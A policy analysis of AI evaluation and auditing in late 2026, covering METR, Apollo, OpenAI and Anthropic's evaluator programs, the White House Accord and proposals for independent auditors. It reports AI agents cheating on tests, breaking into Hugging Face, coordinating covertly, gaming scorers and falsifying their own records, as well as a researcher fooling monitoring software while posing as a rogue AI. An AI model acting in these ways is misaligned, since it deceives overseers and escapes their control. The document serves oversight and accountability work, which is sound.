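The Super Intelligence Force is more open, at least on paper. Trump promised it would deal with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Hindustan Times names two outside participants: David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Neither comes from an AI safety group. Nonprofits can therefore expect a hearing at most, but that is worth having this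 winter. Their best opportunity is the advisory council's report on model control, because the council has to gather evidence on loss of control. An organization with data on agents' unsanctioned actions should send it well before February. Sacks now also sits on the council, so the organization should expect a reader who worries about the cost of regulation.

### Moving closer to the White House

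Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect colleagues still at the center, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA had reported in October that officials from the center would move there.

Supporters of the change make a reasonable argument that it could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's place in the Commerce Department did not protect its directors, and its staff had stopped publishing reports before the new arrangement became public. Officials who brief the White House can warn people with the power to act, and a president who hears about a dangerous model from his own staff may be more willing to fund testing.

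Critics fear that political officials will alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. On that view, the center's results would become advice to the president that he could ignore without explanation. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, argued that the purpose of government testing becomes unclear if the administration encourages the largest companies to test themselves or hire outside evaluators.

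The critics have more evidence so far. Because the reporting line is informal, outsiders have no clear record of who asked for a test or changed a conclusion, and by November the center's new connections had brought it neither a permanent director nor a larger budget. The critics' case would be weaker if the center published a report that embarrassed a major American developer, because it would then be hard to argue that the White House was muting its findings. A permanent director who stayed a year would also weaken their case.

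### The Federation's proposals

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, objected that the NSA director both helps set the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposed that the Defense Department name outside assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers, private institutions that do long-term technical work for government agencies. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by MITRE, a nonprofit.

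These centers already have secure buildings, experienced staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that another layer of review would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because so much is already in place.

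Her other proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. This would be the easier reform to adopt, since publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about a model or a test. If the criteria covered research into defending against AI agents, as well as running power stations or banks, safety nonprofits might be able to apply.

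The proposal for outside assessors would do less for independent safety organizations. The research centers on the list are independent of AI companies but not of the government, which funds them, and the list leaves out independent evaluators such as METR. Because the results would stay classified, the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one. Still, a second team that can tell the NSA director he is wrong would make the measurements more reliable, even if nobody else ever saw them.

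### What a nonprofit gains and gives up

Cooperation with the center is most valuable for measuring dangerous capabilities. If a nonprofit designs a good test of biological or cyber abilities, officials could run it on models without safeguards and compare the answers with classified information. But the nonprofit may have to accept not being told the results. That would make the test harder to improve, because its designers wouldn't know which questions were too easy or which results surprised the officials. They should at least ask for comments on the test itself, which officials could give without naming a model.

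Classified testing interferes most with an organization's ability to publish its findings. Someone who takes part must keep the results secret, even if they show that a model the public already uses is dangerous. That person may also have to be careful about what she writes elsewhere on the same subject. An organization can limit the damage by giving classified work to a few people who do not write its public reports. As with AISI, it should get its right to publish its own unclassified research in writing, and it should decide in advance what it would do if officials asked it to hold something back. For a small group that depends on its public reports, one or two security clearances may not be worth the trouble.

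A nonprofit gives up very little by helping to set standards. NIST still works largely in the open, and anyone can comment on a draft without signing anything. The resulting standards are voluntary, however, and until a law refers to one, the main pressure on companies to adopt it comes from customers and insurers.

Secrecy about incidents is harder to judge. Companies may report more if they can do so in confidence, and the force has discussed letting infrastructure operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences. But CNA reported that some of this year's breakouts by AI agents became public only after independent researchers discovered them. A researcher who had promised the government silence might not have been able to reveal them. Groups that advise the force should therefore ask that each confidential report have a public summary and that someone be required to warn the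 victims by a fixed deadline.

Working with the center doesn't give a nonprofit the power to compel developers, because the center lacks that power itself. Companies can also cite their agreements with the center as proof that new laws are unnecessary, and they may cite a nonprofit's help with the tests as well. The nonprofit can avoid this by publicly supporting mandatory incident reports while it works with the center. If officials offer access only on the condition that it stay silent on legislation, it should decline.

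## Paying for evaluators outside government: METR and others

After the American center stopped publishing reports on how models perform, evaluators outside government kept publishing theirs. Between late September and early November 2026, the Berkeley nonprofit METR released four assessments of AI companies' models or safety work, according to METR's *Updates*, an index of its reports. Donors pay for most of this work, so a president can't end it by firing a director. But METR can look inside a company only if the company agrees. Before giving money, a funder should ask whether it would get an evaluator more access or only more staff.

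### From request to report

METR usually makes an agreement with the developer before it evaluates a leading American model. It doesn't need the developer's permission to test models that anyone can download. METR labels each evaluation in its *Featured Research* as a partnership or as having "no company involvement". Only three are labeled "no company involvement", and all three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

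METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example of a partnership. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR's testers could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A decision to break a rule during a test often shows up there. OpenAI also answered questions about the model in writing.

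METR limits what its own staff know about confidential work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model learn about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR's best-known test measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. To estimate this, testers give the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR runs its tests on Hawk, its own free platform, which it built on AISI's Inspect software.

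METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and wrote that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

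These terms are still better than the ones METR accepted in 2023, when it was part of the Alignment Research Center and tested GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had no right then to disclose its findings outside the labs, and denies that it had audited either model. METR now publishes its findings, and in some reports it states whether a company removed anything important to the conclusions, though not what was removed.

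### Three estimates for one model

Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

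| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts discards data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

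METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks and would not fully automate AI research. This was one of the most important questions about the model, and METR based its answer partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR is working on a harder set of tasks. Its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* says the current set is "close to saturation" and that METR expects to be running the new one on models within 6 to 18 months. Longer tasks are expensive because METR needs to know how long people take before it can compare a model with them, and a 200-hour task is five weeks of full-time work for a skilled person. This work is one of the clearer uses for a donor's money, because METR can write and time the tasks without any company's permission.

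But harder tasks would only help measure what a model can do. METR saw Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior. If a later model cheated less, testers would need to know whether it had become more honest or had learned to hide its cheating. METR doubts that a test before release can settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

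METR tried a broader approach in early 2026 with a pilot study of AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

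As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hardest reasoning in writing, so METR concluded that these models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

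### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that on July 28, METR proposed that companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and that independent researchers ideally investigate the most serious ones. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

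OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents behaved. In an update that day, OpenAI (2026) promised that the two organizations would publish the terms of their engagement as well as their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work. They had agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added about whether the test itself contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI first offered them two days in its offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total.

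*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the investigators could see. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using as well.

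OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. About 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to break into by the permitted method, its creators estimate. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and recruited others to help.

According to early accounts, the agents were stealing answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had not set up.

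Some agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But evaluators rely on these records, so future investigations would be much harder if models learned to falsify them well.

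The agreement left out several of the most important questions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the agents' later break-in to the company's own systems.

The investigators could not be certain of everything within the scope either. They estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity, and they could not rule out that agents had altered some records. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was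 malicious. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some details about how it had trained the unreleased model. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their findings.

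In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers on the forum LessWrong argued over whether the investigation was independent. One objected that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. The same reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice when their data was inadequate.

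The critics describe the terms accurately, but the report still contains much that a company would not want published, such as the agents' experiments with falsifying records. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company. The report is not a full investigation, but evaluators would have been wrong to refuse the work.

Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who instead argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR. An evaluator working for such a body would not need to worry about whether the AI company would invite it back.

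### Money, staff and rules on payment

Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months before mid-August 2026, about seven times the American center's annual funding and close to AISI's annual budget of roughly $80 million. But donors may spread their commitments over several years, and the British government has since given AISI another £120 million. METR is still a small organization. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team.

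METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives government money from AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control. With this many donors, METR could probably keep going if one of them lost interest.

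METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation alone. This is the weakest part of METR's rules, because a company can withdraw the free use it provides. A donor could fix this by giving METR enough money to pay for its own use of the models.

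Other evaluators depend on companies to different degrees. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks what AI systems can do and how much computing power companies are building, can do much of its work with released models and public information, so it is a good choice for a donor who wants published data more than inside access. In October 2026 it received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, more than twice the American center's yearly budget.

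Apollo Research, in London, studies whether models scheme, meaning they pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. In late 2024 it showed that, in staged situations, several leading models sometimes tried to disable oversight or mislead their developers. These tests did not require access to the companies' internal systems, but Apollo has since worked with OpenAI on ways to train models out of such behavior. Staged tests can show that a model is capable of scheming, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would scheme in ordinary work.

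Redwood Research, which helped AISI develop ControlArena, brings its experience of containing models to joint projects. In October 2026, a Redwood employee and a METR employee reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents during three weeks of testing. Their work was much like that of an embedded evaluator, an outsider with standing access to a company, but they had access for only one project.

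### Consent, clearances and elections

Independent evaluators have no legal power over AI companies. A company can refuse to take part, limit the questions or decline to renew an agreement. xAI has given METR access for some evaluations, but it was not among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. AISI and the American center also test by agreement, so moving an evaluation from a government institute to METR does not make it any more compulsory.

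Independent evaluators also generally lack security clearances, so they cannot use secret information about weapons in their tests or find out whether a model has reached the NSA's classified threshold for hacking ability. A philanthropy cannot buy clearances for them, because in the United States an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant.

The problem is worst for biological and chemical weapons. Without classified knowledge, an evaluator may not know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and so may test a model on the wrong ones. Even if it found something alarming, it might be unable to publish the details safely. Governments are better placed to do this work, and donors should be cautious about funding others to replace them.

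Clearances matter much less for evaluating loss of control. The best evidence about whether agents act without instructions is in the companies' own transcripts, and a clearance does not give access to those. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's cooperation, time and computing power, but not state secrets. Independent evaluators are therefore most useful for loss of control, which the American center's listed duties leave out.

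Evaluators must still show that they can keep secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public systems. After an investigation with outside consultants, METR (2026) believed that no sensitive information had been accessed. Companies will have reason to ask about security before they share an unreleased model, so it makes sense for donors to fund it.

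The main advantage of independent evaluators is that political change does not stop them from publishing. METR has published evaluations under both Biden and Trump, and its most detailed incident report appeared the same month members of Congress began asking why the American center had gone quiet. METR's donors could also change their minds, but they are unlikely to do so all at once.

Some people worry that private evaluators will crowd out public ones, and the risk is real. An administration that wants a smaller institute could argue that METR already does the work, and a company could cite a METR evaluation to argue against a law. But crowding out does not explain the American center's decline, which followed the loss of two directors. METR has also helped governments do more. It advises the European AI Office, and at least one government unit uses Hawk. On September 30, METR's president,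 Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on how to anticipate incidents with AI agents. Donors can further reduce the risk of crowding out by asking the evaluators they fund to openly support government testing.

### What a grant buys

METR has much better access and much more money than it did in 2023, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that money has only a limited effect on access. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, and had already restricted access to the main model. A larger grant would not have changed any of that, but it might have paid for more people to read transcripts by hand, so that the investigators could rely less on Sol.

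Still, access is of little use to an evaluator without skilled staff. Wijk and colleagues got more data and more time because they noticed what was missing from the first batch and could explain why it mattered. They were also able to start work the day they reached an agreement with OpenAI. People with these skills are expensive. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, explains that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for them. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". In its progress report, it credits donors with helping it hire new researchers and move some contractors into full-time jobs.

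A grant mostly pays for staff, and good staff can sometimes persuade a company to share more. Open-weight models are the exception, since money and skill are the main limits on testing them and no company can block the findings. AISI estimates that the best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so tests on them also give a rough idea of what closed models could do a little earlier. These tests reveal less about how a company uses its models internally or whether its monitoring works.

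Donors who want to support independent evaluation could start by funding things that do not depend on a company's consent, such as longer tasks, better security, tests of open models, and enough computing time that evaluators do not need free credits. They could also pay for more work on shared evaluation standards such as STREAM and AEF-1, to which METR has contributed.

For work inside companies, the terms matter more than the size of the grant. A donor should ask an evaluator to publish the scope of each agreement, say when a company has removed something important from a report, and keep the right to publish its conclusions about risk even when they rely on confidential evidence. Companies may refuse the last condition because it limits their control over the report. If the leading evaluators all insisted on it, a company would find it harder to choose the most compliant evaluator.

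## Auditors that AI companies hire, and proposals to make them independent

Six technology companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, to check their safety controls. Evaluators like METR already need a company's consent for access, and an auditor the company pays also depends on it for income.

### The White House Accord

The companies made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that Trump signed on September 29 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

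1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and makes sure the company acts on them.

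The first layer covers loss of control as well as misuse, so the accord is broader than the American center's listed duties. The third layer is vaguer than it looks, because it lets a company choose an evaluator, who may only test a model, instead of an auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard notes that it also sets no single testing method and provides for no common auditor appointed by the government. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

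On December 3, members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force and the companies set target dates, CNA reported. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

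Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would check. Because the standards are internal, each company may write its own. An auditor who starts in January could spend the month helping to write the standards and then have to judge whether the company follows them.

### Who has been let in, and on what terms

Two of the companies had promised more than this before the accord existed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators and wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him and promised evaluators "employee-like access". The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts quickly responded with demands of their own.

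The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. Both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published as recently as October 5, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

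Within days, Anthropic agreed to much better terms with METR. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

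Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

On November 16, OpenAI announced its own program with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts the program toward its commitments under the accord.

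| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Lowest tier; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
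| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | Narrower scope than METR proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research group that studies AI behavior | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
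| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They keep readers from mistaking a gap in the evidence for a clean result, but the evidence itself may stay hidden.

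Critics compared the program with Altman's pledge. Evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She argued that outsiders learn what they have missed from staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

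The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. By that account, OpenAI still lacks an auditor. He also quoted three safety researchers who considered the program a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face, and OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly over the sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

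### How the conflict of interest works

The difficulty does not depend on anybody being dishonest. It builds up through a series of ordinary business decisions:

1. The company chooses the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may never get an offer.
2. In a normal audit the company also pays, and a firm with a few large clients cannot easily afford to lose one.
3. The company and the auditor agree on the scope, which lets the company leave out the systems that worry it most.
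4. The company reviews the draft for secrets, and information that it considers a trade secret may also be evidence of danger.
5. When the contract ends, the company can renew it or hire somebody else.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access has a downside.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a company's software for monitoring its AI agents has a serious flaw, and two firms are competing for the audit contract. Firm A wants twelve weeks, six months of agents' transcripts and the right to publish without approval. It would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw. Firm B wants four weeks, would test three safeguards the company picks and would let the company approve its report, but it would have only a 30% chance of finding the flaw.

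Either firm would let the company meet the accord's deadline. Firm B is cheaper, takes up less of the engineers' time and is less likely to leak anything, so a manager who knows nothing about the flaw has good reasons to hire it. Choosing Firm B over Firm A lowers the chance that an outsider finds the flaw from 80% to 30%. The next year, Firm A needs work and offers six weeks instead of twelve, which may lower its chance of finding such a flaw to 50%. Firm B has no reason to improve.

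Companies sometimes have reasons to prefer Firm A. A manager who wants to know about flaws will pay to find them. The Decoder reports an argument that large customers and insurers could demand audits even without a law, and they would presumably trust a firm known for rigor more. Anthropic gave its best terms to METR, which publishes awkward findings. But it did so a few months after the Hugging Face break-in, when critics were watching closely, so five years of routine audits would be a better test of whether companies choose rigorous auditors.

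### Proposals for better terms

On September 18, evaluators and researchers published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had signed by October. The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the companies, which rules out other significant business with them and any payment that depends on the findings. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish with only narrow, time-limited redactions. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

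These conditions leave the choice of evaluator with the company, but they would weaken the threat of replacement. In the example, Firm A could write a harsh report and still have money the next year. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to the letter's terms on access and publication, but OpenAI's program falls well short on access. Some of the signatories' organizations have accepted weaker terms. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal models. Evaluators can defend this as a first step, but a company that gets good evaluators on poor terms has less reason to offer better ones. The signatories wanted conditions like theirs codified and enforced, and pointed to AEF-1, a standard set of terms that METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted early.

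The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, published eight conditions for effective assessment in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. They would affect who selects and pays auditors only if companies or lawmakers adopted them. The center's overview of the debate, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), explains why independence alone would not be enough. Researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and they disagree about which risks matter most. The 80% in the example is therefore generous to Firm A, since nobody can yet quantify an audit's chance of finding a dangerous flaw.

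The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, wants to make the quality of audits easier to compare. It uses a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods designed to work even if someone tries to deceive them. The company would still choose and pay its auditor, but an auditor could no longer sell a four-week review as equal to a more thorough one. A customer, insurer or lawmaker could ask for a particular level. The scale would help only if somebody checked that auditors deserved the levels they claimed.

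### Taking the choice away from the company

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers do not get to certify their own products. Its closest model is financial auditing, in which an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books.

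They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies would still pay for the audits, but auditors would no longer need to please a particular client to get work. If the clearinghouse picked between Firms A and B at random, the average chance of finding the flaw would be 55%. If it also refused to accredit Firm B until its chance reached 60%, the average would be 70%. Firm A would also have no reason to shorten its audits to win work.

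The plan is weaker than the systems it is modeled on in two ways. Because the fee is voluntary, a company that expects a bad report could stay out or leave. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. They want private auditors to do the technical work partly for that reason. But officials who controlled accreditation could still exclude an auditor they disliked, and the American center's loss of two directors in a year shows how exposed such an office would be to political pressure. Congress could make participation compulsory and protect the clearinghouse's staff, but that would require a much stronger law than one creating an opt-in fee.

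A private version would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund under independent management, with rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. Candidates would need a record of adversarial testing and strong security. The AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first, is a precedent. Independent management also helps with the competition law problems that can arise when rival companies pool money.

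| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | The company, unless donors fund the auditor |
| Evaluators' five conditions | The company, from independent organizations | The company or others, never depending on findings and with protection from retaliation |
| AVERI's assurance levels | The company, with a clearer idea of what it is buying | No change |
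| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from accredited firms | Companies that opt in, through fees |
| Pooled private fund | Choice limited to assessors who qualify | Companies jointly, through independent managers |

### What funders can add

Funding for standards goes further than funding for audits, because standards are cheaper to produce. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, less than a third of what Epoch AI received in a single grant in October. This winter is also an unusually good time to write standards, because the companies have to adopt minimum standards for their controls by January 31 and have agreed to meet regularly about best practice. A funder could pay for a public draft that any signatory could adopt, and then for a comparison of what each company adopted.

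Training auditors is slower but may matter more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that few outside organizations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, the Commerce Department agency NTIA had already found a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts who can do this work and the supply, and recommended spending more on training students. Six companies looking for auditors at the same time will make the shortage worse, as would a rule against auditors working at two labs at once. If funders only help existing groups hire, those groups will bid for the same people.

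Donations are especially useful when they replace income that a company could withdraw. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one AI company. A $2 million reserve, paid only if the company ends the contract after an unfavorable report, would give the evaluator a year to find other work. If the company never retaliates, the donors keep the money and can use the same reserve to protect several evaluators. The reserve's managers would need a way to distinguish retaliation from an ordinary end to a contract, perhaps a panel of outsiders who could read the correspondence.

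Somebody should also examine the auditors, and AI companies are unlikely to pay for that. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that a company might buy has a conflict of interest even if it refuses every offer. Faculty's owner, Accenture, advises businesses on technology, so a reviewer should ask what other dealings it has with Anthropic. AVERI accepted money from employees of AI companies, who, Brundage says, "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. METR refuses such donations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but such rules are supposed to restrain OpenAI, among others. A small nonprofit could keep a public register of each audit's scope, payment, redactions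 and later staff moves. The register would cost far less than an audit, and it could begin with the seven engagements Anthropic and OpenAI have already announced.

### Does taking part lend credibility to self-regulation?

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". Critics worry that the involvement of respected nonprofits makes it look like more than that. When OpenAI cites METR and Apollo as evidence that it is keeping its side of the accord, a senator may conclude that a law is not urgent. About 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October that voluntary commitments are not enough and called for an international body to oversee containment and incident reporting, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

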